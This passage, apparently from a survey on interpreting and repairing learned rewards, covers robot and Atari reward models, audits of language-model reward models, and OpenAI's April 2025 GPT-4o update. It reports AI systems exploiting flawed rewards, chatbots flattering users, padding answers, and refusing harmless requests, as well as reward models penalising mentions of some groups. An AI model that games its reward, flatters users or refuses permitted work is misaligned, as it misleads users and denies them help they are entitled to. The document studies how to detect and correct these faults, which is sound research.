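In Itch Scratching, neither more data nor a larger network worked, even with perfect labels and no distractors. A good scratch has to touch the right area, at a new point each time, without pressing too hard. The network's inputs included all the measurements needed to identify a good scratch, but it did not learn to compute this from them. Performance rose sharply when the researchers added one input, "scratched", a hand-written check of whether the robot had just made a good scratch.

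### Probing a network for what it rewards

A *saliency map* marks the parts of an input that most affect a network's output. Michaud and colleagues first suspected from such a map that their grid-world reward depended only on whether a goal was visible. They also made maps for two Atari games by blurring one part of the screen at a time and recording how much the predicted reward changed.

In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against bricks, the ball mattered most. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the score display mattered most, because the network could predict a point by detecting a change in the displayed score. This did not work in Breakout because its display updates one step later.

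When Michaud and colleagues removed the display, the Seaquest reward became much noisier, but a policy trained on it still scored 540 points, 58% of what a policy trained on the true reward achieved under the same conditions. With the display in place, the figure was 41%. The map had correctly identified what the network relied on, but it did not show whether this would harm the policy. Multiplying every reward by ten changes all the outputs but leaves the best policy the same. Swapping the rewards of the two best situations can change the policy completely, even though it barely changes the outputs.

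Tien and colleagues also used saliency maps, but only after their policies had failed. The Reacher map showed that joint speed had a slight positive effect on the learned reward. This explained the spinning only when combined with a record of how widely joint speed varied after the policy was trained. An overseer who saw the map before the policy was trained could easily have dismissed the effect.

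### Simplifying the reward first

Rewards that look very different can favour the same policies. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, exploit this by searching for the simplest reward equivalent to the learned one. They use *potential shaping*, which assigns a number $\Phi(s)$ to each situation $s$ and changes the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$:

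$$r'(s, a, s') = r(s, a, s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $a$ is the action and $\gamma$ is the discount rate. Suppose a robot walks from A through B and C to a goal and receives a reward of 1 for arriving, with no discounting. Let $\Phi$ be 0 at A, 1 at B, 2 at C and 0 at the goal.

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 1 |
| B to C | 0 | 1 |
| C to goal | 1 | −1 |

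Both columns add up to 1, as would the rewards along any other route from A to the goal. But a person reading the shaped reward would think the designer wanted to punish the robot for arriving.

Jenner and Gleave run this process in reverse. They look for the $\Phi$ that makes the reward as close to zero as possible in most places, or as smooth as possible over time, and plot the result. In grid worlds, this recovered a simple reward they had deliberately obscured, even when they had used random shaping to obscure it. Rewards learned from preferences or demonstrations remained noisy and hard to understand. Since shaping could not remove the noise, they infer that much of it reflects real errors. An overseer would know that the reward is faulty, but not necessarily which behavior it rewards.

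The method worked better for a car that has to climb a hill, although the learned rewards were still somewhat noisy. The plots for this task showed the reward only during expert runs, so they would miss a fault like the Reacher spin, which appears in behaviour that no expert shows. An equivalent reward can also be easier or harder to train on, so in practice the simplified reward may not produce the same policy as the original.

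### Training a second policy on the same reward

Many systems train the reward and the policy together, as Christiano and colleagues did for the backflip. The policy can then behave well even if a new policy trained on the final reward would not. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested for this by freezing the learned reward and training another policy on it from scratch.

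In HalfCheetah, they varied how long the original policy trained between rounds of comparisons, while keeping the number of comparisons the same. With more training between rounds, the original policy got better but the fresh policies got worse. Their explanation is that a good policy produces mostly good runs to compare, but a fresh policy starts out behaving badly, and the data contain little about how to improve from there.

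The fault was visible in a small grid world with two rooms. The agent earned reward for staying in the inner room, so the original policies rarely left it, and few comparisons covered the outer room. Single networks sometimes gave the highest reward to squares in the outer room, and some new policies then earned almost nothing. When the researchers averaged five networks, every new policy did at least as well as the original. Averaging hardly affected the original policies, so an overseer who watched only those would have missed both the fault and the repair.

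This audit works on any reward, readable or not, but it requires training a new policy. It shows that a fault exists but not where it is. Someone also has to judge the new policy's behaviour, though these experiments used the true reward for that.

### Growing a decision tree from preferences

*DT-PBO* (2025), which uses comparisons to search for the option a person likes best, argues for models that are readable from the start, because an explanation added afterwards may not match what the model does. A decision tree, like those fitted to the kidney choices, is one such model. Its yes-or-no questions lead to end points, or *leaves*, and each leaf gives a reward. Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Learning with Trees*, grow such a tree from preferences in four stages:

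1. Use the Bradley–Terry formula to give each recorded run a total score.
2. Divide each run's score equally among its time steps. A leaf's reward is the average over all the steps that end up in it.
3. Try every possible new question at every leaf, and add the one that corrects the most wrongly predicted preferences. Repeat until no question helps or the tree reaches a size limit.
4. Remove questions that add too little accuracy to justify a larger tree.

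Suppose three flights of ten steps each have scores of 20, 10 and 0. A tree with a single leaf gives every step the average reward of 1, so all three flights get the same total. Adding the question "is the altitude below 50?" splits the steps between two leaves.

| Flight | Score | Steps below 50 | Predicted total, one leaf | Predicted total, two leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 20 | 0 | 10 | 14.0 |
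| Q | 10 | 2 | 10 | 11.6 |
| R | 0 | 8 | 10 | 4.4 |

The low leaf contains two steps from Q, worth 1 each, and eight from R, worth 0 each, so its reward is 2 ÷ 10 = 0.2. The high leaf's reward is 28 ÷ 20 = 1.4. These two rewards are enough to rank the flights correctly, but the method is crude because it gives every step in a flight equal credit, whether or not the step contributed anything.

Bewley and colleagues compared such trees with neural networks on three simulated aircraft tasks: flying in formation, chasing another aircraft and landing. They trained each reward model on 1,000 simulated preferences over 200 flights. The table shows medians of ten repeats, where 0 means the resulting behaviour was as good as with the true reward, 1 means it was as bad as random behaviour, and a negative number means it was better than with the true reward.

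| Task | Neural network | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Follow | 0.000 | 0.120 |
| Chase | −0.030 | 0.040 |
| Land | 0.014 | 0.050 |

The trees came close to the networks' performance but fell short in all three tasks. In Follow and Land, the trees predicted the preferences more accurately than the networks did, which is another reason not to judge a reward by its accuracy. The performance gap was widest in Follow, where the true reward is a simple weighted sum. This makes sense because a tree can only approximate a smooth slope in steps, but three tasks are too few to establish a pattern. Both kinds of reward tolerated wrong answers in up to about 20% of comparisons.

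The best Chase tree had 17 leaves, few enough to read in full. It correctly gave a low reward below an altitude of 50, and the researchers could trace the reason. The low-altitude leaf contained 30 time steps from four flights. In all 49 comparisons between one of those flights and a flight that stayed just above the limit, the higher flight had won.

They also found faults in the tree. The ideal distance to the other aircraft was 20, but the tree's lowest distance threshold was 43.3, so distance alone did not change the reward below that point. Some splits used features that the true reward did not include. One leaf gave a high reward for being more than 73 away from the aircraft the pilot was supposed to be chasing. That leaf contained a single time step, from a flight that was otherwise one of the best.

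An overseer could find that odd leaf without knowing the true reward, because a high reward for being far away makes no sense in a chase and is based on only one time step. The missing threshold is harder to find, because the figure of 43.3 looks wrong only to someone who already knows that the aircraft should be closer. Bewley and colleagues had the true reward to compare with, and they do not report repairing the tree and training again.

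### When the inputs are pictures

Bewley and colleagues' trees need a list of named features. Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, wanted trees that could also learn from images. In their version, each question gives a probability of going left or right, and the reward is an average over the leaves:

$$R(x) = \sum_{\ell} P_\ell(x)\, r_\ell$$

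$P_\ell(x)$ is the probability that input $x$ reaches leaf $\ell$, and $r_\ell$ is that leaf's reward. The whole tree can then be trained like a neural network. The *soft* reward depends on every leaf at once, so it is hard to trace. A *hard* reward uses only the most likely leaf.

The first task was CartPole, where a cart moves along a track while balancing a pole. The true reward required the pole to stay nearly upright and the cart to stay near the middle of the track. In the training runs, which used random actions, the pole usually fell long before the cart could reach the edge. The tree had three questions, mostly about the pole's angle, and set no clear limit on the cart's position.

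A policy trained on the hard reward scored a perfect 200 from the usual starting position. When the cart started at the edge of the allowed range, it scored 8, compared with 172 for a policy trained on the true reward. A neural reward had the same fault. Kalra and Brown call this *silent misalignment*, because the policy behaves well in the usual setting for the wrong reason. A reader could see the fault in the tree before training any policy.

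The next experiments used grid worlds made of handwritten digits, where the reward on each square was the digit's value. The table shows each policy's result as a percentage of the best possible result.

| Digits | Soft tree | Hard tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 98.1% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| 0 to 9 | 97.3% | 92.9% | 97.7% |

The tree for four digits had three questions, which were easy to interpret as pictures. One separated 1s from 2s by checking for a vertical stroke in the centre. The tree for ten digits had 15 questions, and Kalra and Brown found it hard to work out exactly how it sorted the digits.

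In the Atari games, each question was a small neural network that processed raw video frames. To interpret a question, the researchers sorted frames by how likely it was to send them left and looked at the two extremes. The Breakout tree seemed to reward the absence of bricks instead of the moment when the ball hits one. In the shooting game Beam Rider, the tree gave a high reward when a shot was about to hit an enemy ship and none when the ship blew up. The screen flashes yellow both when an enemy explodes and when the player loses a life, and the tree had apparently failed to distinguish the two. The trained policies stayed at one side of the screen and never fired. A neural reward led to the same behaviour, but the researchers discovered that problem only after training.

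The trees also performed worse in these games. The best tree's average score over the middle half of the results was 29 in Breakout, compared with 49 for the neural reward, and 95 in Beam Rider, compared with 255. Both of those trees used the soft reward, which is the harder one to read.

A decision tree is therefore readable only if its inputs are readable. A pilot can dispute a question about altitude, but if the question depends on a network that processes pixels, the overseer has to probe that network with example pictures, much as Michaud and colleagues probed theirs.

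### Saying why one behaviour is better

An overseer who finds a fault still has to correct it. *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) describes a self-driving car whose training data show drivers stopping for people walking dogs but contain no examples of a dog on its own. The data fit both a reward for stopping only when a person and a dog appear together and a reward for stopping when either appears.

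In their method, a tester picks a situation from the data and the software lists how much each feature contributed to the reward there. If the tester rejects this explanation, the software shows an explanation from another reward that fits the data, and the tester says which is closer to the right reasoning. The software then relearns the reward from these answers and the original comparisons. If the reward is a weighted sum and the explanations are random, each correct answer rules out half of the remaining rewards on average, so ten correct answers would rule out 99.9%.

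They tested the method in five small simulated settings. On a map with lava, the average result in new situations rose from −7.72 to −2.50, the best possible. More ordinary comparisons had stopped helping because they contained nothing new. The form of the explanation mattered a great deal. Saliency maps that showed the size but not the direction of each feature's effect lowered the result in the dog-walking task from −4.19 to −15.6. The tester could confirm that dogs mattered, but not whether the car should stop for them.

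Better-chosen comparisons can also help. In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built tasks in which an agent carries a glass of water that ripples as it moves. In the data, the water often becomes still when the agent reaches its goal, so a network may learn to reward still water. Their method repeatedly picks the run whose rank would be most informative, then requests the comparisons needed to place it in a complete ranking of the runs picked so far. This gave the highest average result in five of six tasks, but the evidence is weak because each was repeated only five times. Asking about the most informative pairs without building a ranking was often no better than ordinary preference learning.

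*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) confirms the basic problem. A simulated robot had to pick up the larger of two cubes, which was always red in training. The learned reward was 98% accurate on new pairs of the same kind, but only 54% accurate, close to chance, when the researchers swapped the colours. When the network worked from camera images, the same swap reduced accuracy from 83% to 17%, so it usually favoured the red cube over the larger one. Training on up to 2,000 comparisons per task made little difference.

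Hwang and colleagues then added a reason to each choice, such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the sentence into a direction in the network's internal representation. Training requires the difference in reward to come from that direction, and penalises any difference that comes from elsewhere. For networks trained on two tasks together, adding reasons raised accuracy on the cube-picking task from 60% to 82% after the colour swap. With reasons for only a quarter of the choices, accuracy still reached 78%. For networks trained on four tasks, however, results on one task were slightly worse with reasons than without.

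A person can read these reasons, but the reward is still a neural network, and an overseer has to swap the colours to find out whether it depends on size rather than colour. A program generated every choice and reason in these experiments, so it is unclear how well the method would work with people who misstate the reasons for their choices.

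## Reading and repairing the reward models that train language models

Reward models used to train chatbots score text of any kind, so an overseer has far more properties to check than the size and colour of a cube. Some researchers test these models only through their inputs and outputs. Others trace a score through the network, edit the parts that produce it, or build the network around named qualities.

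### From a language model to a score

A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Its layers turn each token into a long list of numbers, and a last step uses the final token's list to estimate how likely every possible next token is. To make a reward model, developers replace that last step with one that outputs a single number:

$$r = w \cdot h + b$$

Here $h$ is the final token's list of numbers after the last layer, $w$ is a list of weights of the same length, and $b$ is a constant.

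The result is a weighted sum of features, like the route planner's reward. But a typical model with eight billion parameters has 4,096 features in $h$. Training determined what each one measures, and none has a name. An overseer could print all 4,096 weights and still not know whether the model rewards flattery.

### Scoring every one-token answer

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) carried out the most thorough outside audit in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They had ten public reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", so they did not have to guess in advance which words might cause trouble. Models built on Llama 3 scored about 128,000 answers each, and those built on Gemma scored about 256,000.

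One small Gemma-based reward model gave its highest scores to answers such as "LOVE" (4.56) and "felicity" (4.47). Its scores near the bottom, between about −9.2 and −9.7, went to slurs and words for murder and rape, but also to "Pathologist" and "blacks" (both −9.25). Christian and colleagues found that the models they studied systematically gave low scores to references to some groups, including gay people, Black people and Jews.

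They suggest this is a side effect of training the models to reject harmful answers. If a group's name appears mostly in hateful answers that people rejected, a network can learn to penalise the name itself. A chatbot trained on that reward might then avoid mentioning the group at all, even in a history lesson. This is the same kind of spurious correlation as the route planner's penalty for turns.

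The models also scored common tokens too highly. Models trained for similar purposes, even by the same developer, ranked the answers very differently, so a company that replaces one reward model with another of similar accuracy may change what its chatbot learns. With the original question, scores distinguished more finely among positive words than among negative ones, but a negatively worded question reversed the pattern.

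The researchers also tried reading values directly from chatbots by checking which tokens they were most likely to produce. These were mostly common openings such as "The" and "A", so the reward models were more informative. Chatbots write long answers, which are too numerous to search exhaustively. A Llama 3 model has about 16 billion possible two-token answers alone. For longer answers, the researchers used an algorithm that looks for extreme scores without trying every combination, so it can miss some.

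### Adding typos and changing the style

An overseer who already suspects a flaw in a reward model can change one property of the text and see how the scores change. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) does this with ten kinds of change. Some add noise to users' questions, such as typos, and others vary the style of the answers. None of the changes should make the better answer worse than the other one.

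The audit measures the model's confidence, which is the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula gives to the better answer. Suppose the two answers score 3 and 1, so confidence is 88%. Adding typos to the question changes the scores to 2.2 and 1.7, which lowers confidence to 62%. An accuracy test would count both results as correct, but the audit records the 26-point drop.

The software repeats this for many pairs of answers and calculates how likely such an average drop would be by chance. It also computes an effect size, which is the average drop divided by how much the drop varies between pairs. The model fails if the drop is statistically significant and the effect size exceeds a limit set by the overseer. Ten independent tests at the usual 5% level would produce at least one false alarm about 40% of the time, so the method applies a stricter standard when running several tests.

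An overseer should look at the average drop as well as the effect size, because a drop too small to matter can have a larger effect size than a severe one if it is more consistent. For example, a drop that averages 2 points and varies by 1 has an effect size of 2, while a drop that averages 20 points and varies by 40 has an effect size of 0.5.

Zang and colleagues report that the faults they measured also affect the language models trained on these rewards. Their audit shows which conditions make a reward model unreliable, but not what inside the model is responsible. It also covers only the changes that someone thought to try.

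### Two ways of tracing a score

Looking inside the network might reveal the cause. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes the result. Each part adds its output to a running total, and the total after the last layer is $h$. Because the reward is a weighted sum of the entries of $h$, an overseer can divide it exactly among the parts by multiplying each part's output by $w$, a method called *attribution*.

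*Patching* is an experiment in which the overseer runs the model on a good answer but replaces one part's output with what that part produced for a bad answer. The later layers then run on the substituted output, and the overseer records how much the score changes.

Attribution and patching can give different results for the same part. Suppose an early part directly adds only 0.1 to the score, but three later parts use its output and each add 2. Attribution assigns the early part 0.1. If patching wipes out its output, the later contributions disappear too, and the score falls by 6.1.

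In *reward-lens*, a software library for this kind of analysis, Nadaf (2026) compared the methods on two widely used reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM. Each model has 32 layers and therefore 64 parts. The table shows how well the ranking of these parts by attribution matched their ranking by patching. A score of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order.

| Type of question | Skywork | ArmoRM |
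|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | 0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | 0.075 |
| Average | −0.256 | −0.027 |

For the helpfulness example in Skywork, attribution assigned most of the credit to the feed-forward parts of the last three layers (5.60, 1.90 and 0.91), but patching those parts had almost no effect. Patching had the largest effects in the feed-forward parts of the first two layers (30.31 and 11.53). An overseer who used attribution to choose what to repair would have edited parts that the model did not depend on.

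The numbers are rough because each one comes from a single pair of answers. Patching all 64 parts takes about half an hour per pair on a powerful chip, compared with ten seconds for attribution. Patching also gives an incomplete explanation, because a large effect in the first layers does not mean that they contain the preference. The network can no longer read the text if those layers stop working properly, which would also produce a large effect.

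Nadaf also looked for directions in $h$ that correspond to qualities such as agreement or formality by comparing the network's internal numbers for texts with and without each quality. Of six directions, agreement raised Skywork's score the most. Yet in a separate test with only two pairs of answers, Skywork gave much higher scores to the answers that did not flatter the user. He proposes removing an unwanted direction from $w$ and checking whether a policy trained on the edited reward behaves better, but has not run that experiment.

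### Switching off the taste for formatting

In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) edited reward models internally, without retraining them. They targeted the models' tendency to give higher scores to answers with headings, bold text and bullet points. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that converts a network's internal numbers into a much longer list of components, only a few of which are active at once. Some of these components respond to something a person can recognise, and the tool can also convert the list back into the original kind of numbers.

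The repair has three steps:

1. A language model writes 500 formatted answers and a plain version of each with the same words.
2. The software picks the ten components that rise most strongly and consistently when an answer has formatting.
3. Whenever the reward model scores an answer, the software sets these ten components to zero and converts the rest back.

Most of the components that responded to formatting were in the second to fourth layers. One responded to the double asterisks that mark bold text. A language model labeled it "sections highlighting key features or attributes", which is a reasonable guess from the examples but misses the asterisks. An overseer who relied on that label might have left the component on.

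The researchers tested six reward models on pairs of answers, one correct and one incorrect. The table averages the results across the models. It also includes a cruder edit, which subtracts the average difference between formatted and plain answers from the network's internal numbers.

| Test | Better-formatted answer | Original accuracy | Ten components off | Cruder edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
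| Easy | Correct one | 88.1% | 83.0% | 41.7% |
| Normal | Neither | 74.2% | 73.1% | 52.1% |
| Hard | Incorrect one | 46.2% | 53.5% | 60.8% |

The gain of 7.3 points on the hard test came with a loss of 5.1 points on the easy one. Some of that loss is welcome, since a model that ignored formatting would no longer get easy questions right for the wrong reason. The loss of about one point on the normal test better measures the damage, because formatting there doesn't hint at the right answer.

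But the repair was only partial. If style had no influence, accuracy should be similar on all three tests. The edit reduced the gap between easy and hard from 41.9 points to 29.5, so about 70% of it remained. Other differences in style, such as length, may explain some of the remaining gap.

The cruder edit reduced accuracy on the normal test almost to the 50% expected from guessing. In two of the models, it also reversed the bias, with about 20% accuracy on easy questions and 81% on hard ones.

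Using the ten components from one model to edit another was risky. When Sun and colleagues used Skywork's components to edit a model called Tulu, accuracy rose from 33.9% to 62.3% on the hard test but fell from 91.9% to 54.2% on the easy one. Both models had the same components, but Tulu's score depended on them differently.

In a test of only two pairs of answers, Nadaf found that Skywork penalised formatting. On the much larger test, an earlier version of Skywork was right 88.9% of the time when the correct answer had the better formatting and 47.3% of the time when the incorrect answer did. The difference between versions may explain the conflicting results, but two pairs are too few to rule out a bias towards formatting.

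Sun and colleagues measured how the repaired models choose between existing answers. The spinning robot arm showed that a reward can do well on such pairs but produce a bad policy, so the repaired models still need to be tested by training policies on them.

### Working backwards from the trained chatbot

An overseer may have no access to the reward model at all. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, instead reconstruct a reward from the chatbot's behaviour before and after training. For each question, they take one answer from the trained chatbot and four from the original one. They then train a new network $R$ to identify the trained chatbot's answer:

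$$P(\text{answer } i \text{ is from the trained chatbot}) = \frac{e^{R_i}}{\sum_j e^{R_j}}$$

Maximum-entropy IRL can be used to reconstruct a language model's reward from how its answers changed during training. An answer that became much more common gets a high reward, because something must have encouraged it. In tests where the researchers knew the original reward, the reconstructed one ranked answers similarly, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.89. Several rewards can explain the same change, so the reconstructed reward fits the model's behavior but may differ from the reward that trained it.

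Next, a sparse autoencoder splits the reconstructed reward into components, each with a weight. To find the harmful components, the overseer supplies 100 to 500 examples of reward hacking. The software flags any component that adds to the reward and makes an unusually large contribution on these examples.

For instance, suppose a component for unnecessary caveats usually adds 0.2 to the reward, with a standard deviation of 0.1, but adds 0.5 on the hacked examples. That is three standard deviations above its usual value, which exceeds the threshold of two. A component for answering the question may add more, such as 1.1, but if it usually adds 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.4, the software does not change it.

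The method flagged 22 components in a chatbot that wrote needlessly long answers. Their labels covered elaboration, repetition, caveats and list-like padding. It flagged 19 components in an overcautious chatbot, and these responded to refusals, hedging and safety phrases.

The researchers then retrained each chatbot. Their best method overall used the reconstructed reward with a penalty for the flagged components. Another method, which needed less compute, trained the chatbot to imitate those of its own answers that scored well without the flagged components. The first two columns of results below come from a test in which a separate reward represented true quality, and the last two come from the overcautious chatbot. InfoRM is an earlier method that limits what information the reward model can use.

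| Method | True quality | Excess of score over quality | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 3.52 | 1.86 | 23.4% | 89.8% |
| InfoRM | 3.95 | 1.08 | 14.5% | 90.5% |
| Penalty on flagged components | 4.38 | 0.41 | 8.2% | 91.2% |
| Imitating clean answers | 4.12 | 0.71 | 11.5% | 90.2% |

General abilities stayed within 3% of the original chatbot's. This is stronger evidence of correction than accuracy on existing pairs, because the researchers changed the policy and measured both the fault and possible side effects.

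The main difficulty is that someone has to notice the problem and collect at least a hundred hacked examples before the software can locate it. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the method's use against kinds of hacking that nobody has anticipated. The method also works only after training, when the developer has already paid to train the flawed chatbot.

### Nineteen named scores and a gate

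It may be easier to build named features into a reward model before training than to look for them afterwards. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduced ArmoRM, the second model that Nadaf examined. Its last layer predicts 19 ratings, including helpfulness, correctness, verbosity, safety and code readability. The training ratings came from eight collections of scored answers.

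A second network, the *gate*, reads the user's question and produces a weight for each rating. The weights are never negative and add up to one. Suppose the gate gives safety a weight of 0.7 and helpfulness 0.3 for a question about explosives, but 0.05 and 0.95 for a question about algebra. An answer rated 0.2 for safety and 0.9 for helpfulness would score 0.41 on the first question and 0.865 on the second.

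For any one answer, an overseer can read 19 ratings and 19 weights and see which rating decided the score. But the gate computes new weights for every question, so the overseer has no single list to approve. The overseer would have to test the gate on many questions to learn how it behaves, because it has three hidden layers of 1,024 units.

The names can also be misleading. Wang and colleagues found that most of the ratings rose strongly with verbosity, so a high rating for helpfulness partly meant that an answer was long. They corrected each rating $r_i$ by subtracting a multiple of the verbosity rating:

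$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbosity}}$$

They chose each $\lambda_i$ so that the corrected rating had no overall correlation with verbosity on a reference collection of answers. An overseer can read and change this repair, which is an advantage of named ratings. But zero overall correlation can hide a preference for long answers to some questions and short answers to others. A policy in training may also soon write answers unlike those in the collection, and for these the correlation may not be zero.

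Several ratings also overlap. Helpfulness appears twice, once rated by people and once by GPT-4, because the two groups of raters followed different instructions. An overseer who wants helpfulness to count for less has to find and change both.

The named ratings did not make the model less accurate. ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, while an ordinary reward model of the same size scored 83.6.

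### What a named score can carry

Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, criticise ArmoRM for repeated ratings, uneven data and a lack of tests of whether the individual ratings were accurate. They use a *concept bottleneck*, in which a network first scores a fixed list of concepts and then computes its output from those scores alone. Their ten concepts include honesty, safety and readability. GPT-4o judged which of two answers was better on each concept. The model combines the concept scores into a reward, using weights that depend on the question.

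To reduce the number of labels needed, their software selects the ones it estimates will be most informative. This made the concept scores accurate sooner than choosing labels at random, but the model's accuracy at predicting which answer people prefer stayed about the same. A reward model can therefore predict preferences about equally well with better or worse concept scores, so an overseer has to test the scores separately.

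Even an accurate score can carry extra information. Suppose a reward model gives every answer equal scores for honesty and truthfulness, except that flattering answers get 0.01 more for honesty. Weights of 50 on honesty and −50 on truthfulness would then add 0.5 to the reward of flattering answers and nothing to the reward of any other answer. Both scores would still pass an accuracy test, and flattery is not among the scored attributes.

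Researchers call this *leakage*. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue that the usual training method does nothing to prevent it, because the method requires each score to contain the information about its concept but does not require it to exclude other information.

They tested this by leaving properties off the concept list. In one set of images, the task was to name an object's shape, and the list omitted its horizontal position. The network's internal scores still removed 28.1% of the uncertainty about that position, beyond what the listed concepts could explain. In an ordinary network with no concepts, the figure was 35.0%.

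The concept network identified the shape correctly 99.9% of the time. The researchers then added a training penalty for any information a concept's score carried beyond the concept itself. With a strong penalty, the measured leakage fell to zero and accuracy fell to 24.9%. So the listed concepts were of little use for this task, and the original network's accuracy came mostly from unlabeled information in the scores.

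Leakage also undermines repairs. In some tests, the network made more errors as the researchers replaced more of its concept scores with the correct values. An overseer who fixes a wrong honesty score could likewise make a reward worse if the score also carried other useful information.

The amount of leakage varied greatly. For photographs of birds, it was only 3.8%, the same as in an ordinary network. The strong penalty cut it to 2.4% but lowered accuracy from 77.6% to 73.5%. These results also come from image classifiers, not reward models. Laguna and colleagues found a related warning sign in language models. When a model had probably been trained on their preference data, its internal numbers were strongly correlated with the concepts, and extra concept labels did not help.

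The risk depends on how a reward model is trained. Laguna and colleagues train the concept scores and the final reward together, so the scores can change in whatever way improves the reward. ArmoRM's ratings are fixed before its gate learns to combine them, and the gate cannot produce negative weights. That rules out the trick with honesty and truthfulness, but a rating can still pick up something else from its own training data, as ArmoRM's ratings did with verbosity.

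### Thousands of adjustable components

*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes SARM, a reward model that uses features learned by the network instead of qualities named in advance. SARM places a sparse autoencoder halfway through a language model and discards the later layers. The reward is a weighted sum of the autoencoder's components. The largest version has about 65,000 components, of which at most 192 are active for any answer. SARM learns the weights from ordinary preference data, without ratings for named qualities.

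After training, GPT-4o labels each component from examples of text that activate it. One component, labeled "Harmful actions and advice", has a negative weight, and another, labeled "Ethical considerations", has a positive weight. Both weights seem sensible, but the examples for "Ethical considerations" include an ordinary sign-off inviting the user to ask more questions. If that example is typical, the positive weight partly rewards a stock phrase, and an overseer who read only the label and the weight would approve it.

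To test whether the weights are adjustable, Zhang and colleagues found the component most associated with safe answers and multiplied its weight by a constant. Scores for good answers to safety questions rose, which follows from the arithmetic because increasing a weight changes the score whenever the component is active. The useful result is that scores for all other answers hardly changed. The researchers measured only scores and did not train a policy to see whether it became safer.

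Leakage is possible in this design too. The autoencoder stays fixed while the model learns the reward, but the layers that feed it keep changing and could learn to activate a component for new reasons. The researchers label the components after training, which gives an overseer a chance to notice this if the examples reveal the new reason.

SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a newer test, compared with 71.8 for Skywork and 66.5 for ArmoRM. Its two smaller versions scored 62.5 and 64.2. In the largest version, replacing the trained autoencoder with a random layer of the same size lowered the score to 68.4, so the components seem to improve the model's performance as well as make it easier to interpret.

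### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more *sycophantic*, telling users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. According to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which OpenAI published a few days earlier, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

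OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, so the new signal probably added to the problem. These ratings are an example of biased labels, and researchers have also compared black-box rewards with rubrics when labels are biased.

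Changing only the weights in a mixed reward can reverse what it encourages. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer at −1 and the user signal scores it at +1. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the answer gets −0.6, but with weights of 0.4 and 0.6, it gets +0.2. Neither signal has changed, so an overseer who checked each one separately would miss the reversal.

Before the release, the model did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision. The user trial could hardly have shown whether the testers were right, because it measured much the same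 approval that the new signal rewarded.

OpenAI noticed the problem within two days of completing the release. Late on Sunday, April 27, it changed the model's system prompt, and on Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. These changes removed the bad behaviour quickly, without anyone having to establish which signal had caused it. Correcting the reward would have required knowing the cause, and the published account gives only a probable one.

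OpenAI said that it would add tests for sycophancy and let behaviour problems block a release even when the metrics look good. Its Model Spec, a public document describing how its models should behave, already explicitly discouraged sycophancy when the update went out.

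## Rules and rubrics as language-model rewards

A written policy such as OpenAI's Model Spec affects training only if something scores answers against it. A year before the flattering GPT-4o update, OpenAI published a direct way to do this for safety policies in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024). The method splits a policy into short statements, has a language model judge whether each one is true of an answer, and combines the judgements with weights. Researchers later extended the idea to rubrics, with a separate checklist for every question. In both methods, an overseer can read the list and the weights, but the judgements come from a neural network.

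### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

Mu and colleagues wanted to rely less on human safety labels, which were slow to correct. In one experiment, people ranked answers to requests about self-harm, and some favoured answers that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help users in other countries. Correcting such a preference often means collecting labels again.

Their method starts from *propositions*, yes-or-no statements about an answer, for instance that it contains a short apology or that it criticises the user. If someone asks for criminal advice, the ideal answer apologises briefly and declines without a lecture. If a harmless question merely sounds dangerous, the ideal answer helps. The grader reads the question and the answer and estimates the probability that each proposition is true. The total reward is

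$$R = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i\,p_i$$

$R_{\text{helpful}}$ comes from an ordinary neural reward model trained only on judgements of helpfulness. Each $p_i$ is the probability of a proposition, or of a combination such as "ideal refusal", and $w_i$ is its weight. There are 18 to 23 of these features, depending on the type of answer the policy requires.

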